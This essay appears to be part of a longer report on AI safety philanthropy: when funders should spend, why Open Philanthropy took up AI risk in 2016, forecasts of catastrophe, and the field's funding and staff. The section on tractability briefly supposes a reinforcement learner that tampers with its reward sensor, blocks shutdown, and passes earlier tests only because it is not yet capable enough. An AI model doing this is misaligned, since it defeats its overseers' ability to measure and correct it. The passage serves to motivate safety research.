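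But the early group may have prepared for the wrong kind of AI. If only 30% of its work stays relevant to the systems people eventually build, its advantage falls to about 0.75 (2.5 × 0.3), and waiting is better. The choices are equal if 40% stays relevant. If the funder can also invest the money at 7% and later hire 1.4 researchers for each one it could hire now, 56% of the early work has to stay relevant for the choices to be equal.

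The 20% growth rate overstates the funder's effect, because some of the recruits would have joined the field anyway. If half would have, the funder adds nearer 10% a year, and the group is only 1.6 times as large after five years. The 30%, however, is too low if people can change what they work on. A researcher whose project proves useless may still know how to run experiments and train students, and can move to a better project. General training keeps more of its value than a bet on one research programme, which is also why Ord preferred to build up flexible resources first.

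The example also assumes that the funder has five years. Suppose instead that transformative AI might arrive after three, when the early group has 1.7 members and the later researcher hasn't started. If 30% of the early group's work is relevant, the group counts as about 0.5 researchers and the delayed money counts for nothing. Even with most of the early work wasted, and ignoring interest, spending now is better if the chance of AI arriving that early is above about a third.

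### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines these considerations in one calculation. It models a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism movement has set aside for risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each year the funder divides its capital between research, influence over the people building AI, and savings, aiming to maximise the probability that AGI goes well.

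With Cook's central guesses, the stock of useful research changes each year by

x^0.3 − 0.03 × (research so far)

where x is the year's spending on research. The exponent means that ten times as much money in one year buys only about twice as much research. Spreading the same money evenly over ten years buys about five times as much as spending it all in one, before interest and depreciation. This is how the model represents the need for calendar time. The second term makes 3% of past research irrelevant each year. Influence fades much faster, with half of it gone in 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

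Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in preparedness, and Cook and Corlouer weight it by the probability that AGI arrives in each year. The return on the funder's savings starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Cook and Corlouer then search for the spending plan with the highest overall chance of success. The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. They report more than one figure for the hard cases.

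| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most about 3% a year and concluded that this was probably too slow. The best plan beats spending a constant 4% a year by about 39% in the medium-difficulty case with a median AGI date of 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a median of 2050. When the problem is hard and AGI is far away, a small gain in preparedness barely changes the chance of success, so a funder can do better by saving until it can afford a large one.

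The model's inputs, around 40 in all, are weak. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The starting capital of $4 billion comes from an estimate of $32.3 billion for the whole movement, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the post's publication. Without his money, the movement's capital would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, rather than the 21% on which the guess of 20% was based. In the model, slower growth and a smaller starting sum both favour slower spending.

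Cook later allowed for uncertainty by repeatedly drawing nearly all the inputs at random. The best constant rate was then 4% to 6% a year. When he let the rate change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warns that he used few samples, but these results are probably a better guide than the 35% in the table, which applies only if a funder is confident that the problem is hard and the date is early.

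An earlier model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, gave lower spending rates. Its best plan is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and to spend about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades. The best rate did not exceed 5% even with an aggressive timeline. One reason may be that the earlier model counts money left over after AGI as valuable, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well. A funder who cares only about whether AGI goes well should therefore spend faster than one who also expects good uses for money afterwards.

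Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. Academics and AI companies may solve some of the problems without the funder's money, and the model has no good way to include this. It also holds diminishing returns constant, although early grants may create organisations that can use later money better. In a second version, they separate things that grow, such as skills and trust, from direct work whose usefulness fades quickly. The funder then does most of the direct work around the time it expects AGI, and spends 5% to 10% of its capacity a year on such work if the median date is 2030. This is close to Ord's ordering, although they reached it differently.

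### How shorter timelines changed funders' reasoning

Before its renaming, Coefficient Giving called it a "uniquely high-impact" time for new philanthropists to enter AI safety, and said many experts expected AI to become smarter than humans within a decade. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. The head of the programme had also come to expect it sooner, because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, agents that write software, and the revenue growth of AI companies. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building.

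Coefficient Giving's second reason for speed is that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It wants these organisations to be ready for new donors, though it admits that the amount and timing of those donations are unclear. It is also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare, so this argument doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

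Coefficient Giving claims that money is worth more today than later, but does not measure how much more. The claim is modest if the money would otherwise be invested at 7% a year, because two years of hiring and learning would have to be worth only a little more than 14%. At the 20% growth that Cook assumed for donors' capital, they would have to be worth 44%, which is harder to believe of an organisation that can already afford to hire everyone suitable. Coefficient Giving itself finds more promising projects than people to work on them, which is a good reason to fund training early but a weaker reason to give organisations more money than they can use.

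Coefficient Giving has changed how it works as well as how much it gives. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A team it created in 2025 plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Faster decisions give a funder less time to discover that it has misunderstood a project, which is a drawback in a young field. That drawback is easier to accept if a month's delay uses up a noticeable part of the time left before transformative AI.

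Other funders and advocates point to political deadlines. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, funded polling and media work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions while they were politically vulnerable, because it expected rebuilding them later to cost far more. *we need unhobbled donors* makes a similar argument about the 2026 US midterm elections. Its author, who works in AI safety communications, policy and field-building, is highly confident that donors should give sooner but less sure how much sooner. The essay also claims that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. That is plausible if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2038, a donor who has already spent everything will miss a decade of opportunities, including some that nobody can foresee now.

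A nearer deadline also favours spending early money on direct research and experienced staff over the slow growth that Ord recommended when the expected date was 25 years or more away. At 20% annual growth, one researcher becomes a group of 2.5 in five years but only 1.4 in two, so recruiting beginners has less time to produce results. Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can study systems that probably resemble the ones they are worried about.

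Nobody knows whether the deadline is near, however. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates with a portfolio of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether even people who take early dates seriously should prioritize them. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques look most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon, while building a strong AI safety community in China looks more valuable if it arrives later. That community would probably take a long time to build, so even a funder who expects a late arrival would lose something by putting off all its spending.

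## Why did a large funder choose AI risk in 2016, and how is its scale judged now?

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016 because Karnofsky thought the cause did extremely well on importance and neglectedness, and well enough on tractability. He published his reasons at length, along with his doubts. Importance mattered most in the decision, but informed people's estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

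### The 2015 investigation

GiveWell's staff had been discussing AI risk since at least 2011, mostly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a shallow investigation, meaning a brief look at whether an area deserves more research. The two main dangers it describes are that governments or others might use advanced AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, and that somebody might build a very capable system with a badly specified goal and lose control of it.

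The investigators first asked why mainstream computer scientists had paid these arguments so little attention, since the neglect would have been a bad sign if there were good reasons for it. They contacted senior computer scientists, attended a conference on the subject, and read an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), then the most detailed argument for the danger. They found the critics largely unconvincing. Many critics attacked the idea of a conscious machine with hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom worried about a machine that faithfully pursues the wrong objective.

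Many machine learning researchers had recently signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", but it wasn't clear how many of them worried about losing control of advanced systems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if many did worry, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, that was also a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the question weren't doing so. A careful rebuttal would have weakened the case for concern, so the argument isn't circular. But it depends heavily on the lack of one, and busy researchers may not bother to rebut an idea they consider far-fetched.

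AI safety was a tiny field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, which attracted about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million. That response strongly suggested that researchers would take the money, but it gave little reason to think their work would reduce the danger.

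Open Philanthropy's main worry about starting early was that its work might prove redundant. The largest risks were probably decades away, and others might do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand. But some risks could arrive sooner, and a mature research effort might take years to build.

### Karnofsky's case for importance and neglectedness

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One of its more concrete tests is whether AI could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at a similar cost and without help.

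He thought, with moderate confidence, that there was at least a 10% chance of this within 20 years, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Expert surveys supported his view, but he suspected that the respondents answered without much thought and that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI. He relied more on long discussions of the remaining technical obstacles with three advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were fairly junior researchers and close friends of his, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

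In his May 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same main title as the earlier investigation, Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, given that people would try to prevent one. He still rated the cause's importance as extremely high because the possible loss was so large. He thought the stakes exceeded those of any US policy issue the team had considered, by more than enough to make up for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years.

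He also rated neglectedness as high. A few organisations worked on the risks, but most of them were connected to the effective altruism movement, and few of their staff had experience in mainstream AI research. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size.

However, few projects were ready for a grant. In 2016 Karnofsky mainly committed the time of senior staff, which was scarcer than money. He normally preferred causes that already had plenty to fund, but he made an exception because he thought a year of preparation would put Open Philanthropy in a much better position to find good grants later.

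### Why tractability was the main doubt

Karnofsky had long considered AI risk important and neglected. His biggest reservation was that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and work on something so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much by then that current technical research would no longer apply.

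This doubt eased for two reasons. He came to think that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, in which case current methods were more likely to remain relevant. He also had more conversations about open technical problems, which persuaded him that there was substantial work worth doing whenever transformative AI arrived.

One such problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. An early system from the AI company DeepMind learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. A much more capable system acting in the real world might get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from shutting the system down or undoing the change. It could pass every earlier test simply because it wasn't yet able to do this. Researchers in 2016 could already try to design learning systems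 without this incentive.

The earlier date only made research less likely to become obsolete. Researchers had a list of open problems to work on, but nobody yet knew whether solving them would prevent a catastrophe. Karnofsky therefore rated tractability no higher than reasonable.

He also thought funding could be worthwhile even if the first research proved inessential, because it would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks, who could turn to better problems as the technology became clearer. He saw slow, steady support for growing fields as one of the things philanthropy does best. But the value of a larger field only partly offset the risk of funding useless research, because he expected the field to grow best if its members were doing good and plausibly useful work, and thought a community would be hard to build at all without concrete problems to work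 on.

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, gave another reason for this strategy in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He pointed out that nobody can run several experiments on the long-run future to see which interventions help, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. He admitted that growth might not be the right goal. This is a weakness of the strategy, because a field can grow for years without making anyone safer.

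### The reservations Karnofsky published

Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", where his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced one another's views. Partly to counter this, his team looked for sceptics among AI researchers it didn't already know well, and had held 25 conversations by the time he published.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he first came across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and initially guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned. He later decided that no academic field had taken on the problem, so there was no group of experts whose silence counted as evidence against the risk. This removed a reason for doubt, but it also meant that no outside experts could check the case for concern. If the only people who specialise in a risk are those who already worry about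 it, a funder can't learn much from finding that the specialists are worried.

He listed several other ways in which he could be wrong:

- His estimate of when transformative AI might arrive rested on limited information, some of which he could not share.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, which would make early work look wasteful in hindsight.
- Well-funded AI companies and academics might pursue all the useful research without philanthropic help.
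- It might be impossible to plan usefully for a risk so distant and poorly understood.
- Publicity about the risks might encourage inaccurate reporting and premature regulation.

Most of these would make the grants worthless, but the last could make them harmful. Karnofsky thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably have been unhelpful, and feared that talk of regulation could turn researchers against the subject. His estimate of marginal value therefore had to allow for a negative result, which a tractability score cannot represent if its minimum is zero.

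### How 80,000 Hours scored AI risk

80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion with numerical scores. In its early 2017 profile of the problem, Robert Wiblin gave AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, a total of 27. He estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years. About $10 million a year was being spent on preventing it, and he thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%.

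On the scoring table, a scale score of 15 corresponds to removing a risk of about 3%. Doubling the effort would then lower the probability of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or 0.0003 points for each of 100 extra workers. In 2016 the organisation ranked AI risk as over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, which ranked lowest of the ten areas, according to a summary in Effective Altruism Concepts.

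The 1% for solvability is the least certain of these inputs. It is a cautious guess by the standard of Kwa's argument, because it is at the bottom of the range he considered normal. But Wiblin also reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. The combined score treats money and labour as interchangeable, so under those conditions it understated the value of a suitable researcher and overstated the value of a dollar.

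80,000 Hours has since become more worried. In its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at about 10%, while noting expert estimates from 0.5% to over 50%. The organisation's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* also counts the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power as part of the problem, which is now broader than the one Wiblin scored.

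### How to build an estimate of scale

There is no official figure from the largest funder to start from. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* explains that the organisation has no institutional view on AI, because its staff and grantees often disagree. Anyone who wants a number has to build one from three parts:

scale = P × S × V

P is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it. S is the share of P that solving the problem would remove, and V is the value a catastrophe would destroy.

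S may be less than one. For example, good safety methods would not help much against a government that refused to use them. Lowering both S and tractability because the research is hard would count the same difficulty twice, so a scorer has to keep them separate.

In an invented example, P is 4%, S is a half and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Solving the problem would then save 160 million lives in expectation. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present population, with each person living for 80 years, V would rise to about 100 trillion lives and scale to 2 trillion. Counting future people makes the problem 12,500 times as large. But it multiplies the scale of every extinction risk by the same factor, so it can put AI safety far ahead of malaria but not ahead of work on pandemics that could kill everyone.

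For a funder who counts only people alive today, an early catastrophe is much worse than a late one. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years loses all 40 if the catastrophe happens tomorrow, but only 10 if it happens in 30 years. By 2100, most people now alive will have died of something else. A delay of a few decades hardly matters to a funder who counts the next million years.

Even so, the case for AI safety in 2017 did not depend on future generations. By Wiblin's figures, another $10 million would have prevented over 2 million deaths in expectation among the 7.5 billion people then alive, at about $4 each. If the money had been a thousand times less effective, preventing a death would have cost about $4,000, roughly as much as it does through very good global health charities. But the 1% figure for solvability is such a weak guess that a thousandfold error is possible.

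P is the hardest part to estimate. One method is to split it into steps. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes how Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of several conditions that would have to hold for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe. His final estimate was over 10%, and reviewers who used the same model got different results.

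The disagreement is unsurprising, because small differences at each step multiply. Five steps at 60% each give a total of 8%, while five at 80% give 33%. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Forecasters who forget this, or who leave out other routes to the same disaster, will usually get too low a figure. But steps that each sound plausible can produce a high total even when nobody has good evidence for any of them.

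### What experts and superforecasters predict

The other method is to ask people for the probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in a tournament between June and October 2022. FRI's *Forecasting Existential Risks* compares experts, who specialised in the risks in question, with superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants, split roughly evenly between the two groups, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, to give each side a reason to share its best arguments.

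The experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave 2.13%. For human extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice the chance they gave for AI. Yet they thought AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, their forecasts would imply an expected death toll of around half a percent of the world's population for each risk. A funder who counts only those deaths would have little reason to prefer either problem on grounds of scale, but one who also counts future generations would put AI well ahead, even using the superforecasters'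 sceptical probabilities.

FRI later ran a smaller study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here included permanent collapse as well as extinction. The table compares these forecasts with the others. Its last column assumes the event would kill 8 billion people, so the figure is an upper limit where the forecast includes collapse.

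| Forecasters | Event | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, smaller study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 10 million |
| Superforecasters, tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Experts, tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 240 million |
| 80,000 Hours | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | about 10% | 800 million |
| Concerned group, smaller study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 1.6 billion |

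The highest probability is about 170 times the lowest, a difference of more than four points on the 80,000 Hours scale and enough to change which problem ranks first. But even the lowest figure, 10 million expected deaths, is a large problem, so someone who accepts it still can't dismiss AI safety without looking at neglectedness and tractability.

Discussion in the smaller study did little to close the gap between the two groups. They were much closer on a broader, longer-term question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. This matters to funders because a danger that develops over centuries leaves other people far more time to deal with it.

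FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts and superforecasters on 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This weakens the usual reason for preferring superforecasters but gives no reason to prefer the experts. Accuracy over three years may also have little to do with accuracy about 2100.

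FRI has since started surveying a larger panel repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round, which again covered the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. For many questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which can separate disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. Both matter, since the 2022 superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would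 arrive by 2070.

Experts and superforecasters now seem close on when AGI would arrive. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Comparison with 2022 is rough because the participants and questions differ, but it suggests that any remaining gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts comes mostly from different views of how dangerous AGI would be.

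### Is the probability tiny or unknowable?

Some AI researchers have thought the danger is too remote to work on. Andrew Ng, the best-known example, compared it to overpopulation on Mars and said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever. Karnofsky accepted that certain forms of advanced AI could be that far away, but he found no systematic argument that they were, and he knew of many qualified researchers who disagreed. The 2026 forecasts make Ng's timeline harder to defend as a reason to do nothing now.

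Other sceptics accept that powerful AI is coming but doubt that it will be catastrophic. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Wiblin discusses, expects machines to surpass people at every task, but so gradually, and with power spread so widely, that nobody gains decisive control. This objection is more serious because predicting that powerful AI will arrive sooner doesn't answer it. Wiblin replies that people buy fire insurance without being sure that their house will burn down. That is a good answer to somebody who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, but a poor one to somebody who thinks it is one in a million. Whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on how much of the risk it removes.

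Perhaps nobody can assign a meaningful probability at all. The estimates of two informed groups differed by a factor of 170, which is some evidence for this, and Karnofsky had long believed something similar about predictions of technology. A funder still has to choose, though, and refusing to fund AI safety because the probability is unknown in practice treats it as low. Karnofsky held moderately that the probability was at least 10% and firmly that it was at least 1%. Giving both figures is more useful than giving one because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the less reliable 10% figure.

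People sometimes add that AI researchers have always promised too much. Karnofsky later responded on his blog, Cold Takes, by citing a review which found that hype about AI probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme even the best-known predictions of that period were. He disclosed that this review, like some of the others he relied on, came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time, so the echo-chamber worry applies here too.

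### When a high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which applies even if the pessimists are right about the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century might expect it to be likely in later centuries too, and then humanity probably doesn't have a long future to save.

In the simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. Having survived this century, humanity can then expect a total value of v/r, including the century just completed. If a funder removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the chance of survival rises by f × r, so

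value of the reduction = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of it. If the risk is 20% per century, survival becomes two percentage points more likely, and the future is worth five centuries. If the risk is 0.2% per century, survival becomes only 0.02 points more likely, but the future is worth 500 centuries. The programme is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, and removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

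A higher risk can also lower the programme's value. If the programme removes one percentage point of risk instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth half a century when the risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%. A funder who quotes a high probability of catastrophe and then multiplies it by a million years of future lives is making two assumptions that are hard to reconcile.

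The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 20 centuries, which is 200 times as much as under constant risk. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that the risk would fall this way, and a 90% chance that it would stay constant, would still value the cut at about two centuries. If the danger is temporary, a higher risk today makes prevention more valuable, as most advocates of AI safety assume.

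Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall. The risk would have to become very low fairly soon and stay there for a very long time, even though many people blame new technology for the present danger. Advocates can answer that AI is unusual, because a safe and very capable system could help control later risks, including those from other AI systems. That is possible, but it is an additional claim, and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 provide no evidence for it.

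His argument is much weaker against a case based on people alive today. Their deaths would be just as bad whether humanity had another century left or another million years, and the expected number of them that a programme saves still rises in proportion to how much it reduces the risk.

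## How neglected is AI safety now?

AI safety is far less neglected than it was when Open Philanthropy took it up. Philanthropists gave it more than half a billion dollars in 2025 and will probably give well over a billion in 2026. About 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025. Both totals are still small compared with the AI industry's spending and workforce, and some kinds of safety work have received very little of the new money.

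### How spending has grown

The published estimates measure different things, so joining them into a single curve would be misleading. The earliest, from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), is about $9 million in total funding for 2017. It appeared in February of that year, so it was partly a forecast, and it covers AI companies' own safety researchers as well as non-profits. The post measures funding because money is easier to assess than research output. But several researchers had recently left non-profits for DeepMind and OpenAI, where higher salaries raised the total without a matching increase in work.

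80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts AI safety spending in 2019 at about $40 million. This includes only money from the effective altruism movement, and 80,000 Hours calls its figures "extremely rough estimates". Since this narrower count is much larger than the earlier one, spending must have grown quickly in the two years to 2019, by more than fourfold if both estimates are right.

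The most recent figures cover only one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. These sums are for technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy but doesn't list it as part of these sums, so its total spending on AI safety is probably higher.

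However, a commitment made in one year can cover several years of spending. The 2026 total includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also includes $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Counting multi-year grants in full when the funder approves them makes a fast-growing field look more crowded than it is.

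### Who pays

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a list of the main funders. The figures below come from the November edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and many are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Staff member's statement |
| OpenAI Foundation (non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants by 1 November |
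| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | Target since withdrawn from its website |
| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund) | unknown | $100M | Plan; over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Dustin Moskovitz) | $35M | $64M | Main grant round; not all for AI |
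| Lightcone Commons (joint fund of several donors) | $0 | $45M | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (pooled fund for urgent projects) | about $15M | $40M | Private information; another Manifund estimate is $25M |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | $11M | Projected from ten months; overlaps with Coefficient Giving |
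| GTR AI Safety Fund (German investor Jan Beckers) | unknown | about $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projected from ten months; overlaps with the Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Transformative AI Fund (2025 figure is for its predecessor) | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate; overlaps with Lightcone Commons |
| Sum of the rows | $566M | $1,852M | |

Double counting hardly affects the totals. BlueDot passes on some of Coefficient Giving's money, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving's money, these overlaps would add up to only about $16 million in 2026.

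More seriously, some of the planned money may never arrive. In June the OpenAI Foundation had said only that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this had happened. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million and Astralis $60 million, while Longview and Macroscopic only repeat what they gave in 2025, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.5 billion, still more than two and a half times the total for 2025.

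The 2025 column is firmer, but it depends on definitions. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. Its public database shows $324 million from its AI fund, and Manifund counts $409 million by adding a second fund for catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row includes causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the fund's 89 grantees by their website descriptions and found that about 86% of the money went to AI.

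Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which lists $3.5 billion in AI safety funding since 2007. It is useful for looking up individual grants but less reliable for totals. Manifund acknowledges that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

### How many people work on it

In September 2025, an analyst counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety at 67 organisations, and about 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work at 49. The same analyst had estimated a total of 400 people in 2022. By these figures the field would have grown by about 40% a year, though part of the increase comes from organisations the first count missed.

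The analyst found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then guessed the size of each from its website, LinkedIn and publications. This method misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. Readers thought these people included many university researchers, and one suggested searching Chinese research institutes. The method also counts some people who mostly do something else. Someone who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the list credits with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

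The omissions are probably larger than the overcounting. One reader noticed that the analyst kept revising past figures upwards and suggested that the true number might be one and a half to two times as high. The analyst attributed some of the revision to a change of method. The newer model applies each organisation's 2025 headcount to every year since it started, which exaggerates the field's past size and so makes growth look slower, at 21% a year for technical staff.

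AI safety now looks less neglected when measured by spending than by staff. 80,000 Hours gave AI risk 8 points for neglectedness in 2017. On the same scoring table, the 2025 figures would give it about 4.5 points for spending but almost 6 for staff. The table is based on $100,000 per worker, but philanthropists gave over $500,000 in 2025 for every person in the count, including people whom companies and governments pay. High salaries, computing costs and multi-year grants probably explain much of the difference. A funder who looks only at budgets will therefore overestimate how many people are already working on the problem.

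### What to count

Philanthropy pays for only part of the work on AI safety. The 2025 count includes about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Readers thought this was too low, and the analyst agreed that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. A rough model from 2023 valued four companies' safety teams at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, based on what a non-profit would have paid for the same people, at about twice their salaries. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, so adding the companies would have raised that figure by about 70%.

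Safety research at AI companies can reduce the danger, so it belongs in an estimate of the total effort on the problem. But philanthropists can't redirect it, and companies might withhold results that would embarrass them or help a competitor. An assessment of whether independent researchers have enough money should exclude company research.

Government institutes add perhaps 135 people to the count, including about 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. Some public money is hard to separate from private money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Adding its budget to the table of philanthropic funders would count some money twice.

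Ordinary research on making AI reliable is the hardest part of AI safety spending to count. The 2023 model's estimates of what universities contributed ranged from $220,000 a year, counting only academics connected to effective altruism, to $64 million, which includes work by others on related problems. This research is mostly indirect effort, and a funder who adds it to total spending and also lowers tractability because of it would count it twice.

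### What to compare it with

AI companies raised $211 billion from investors in 2025, 85% more than in 2024, according to Crunchbase and HumanX figures reported in *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026). That is about 370 times philanthropic funding for AI safety that year. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew only slightly faster than investment in AI, so the ratio barely fell.

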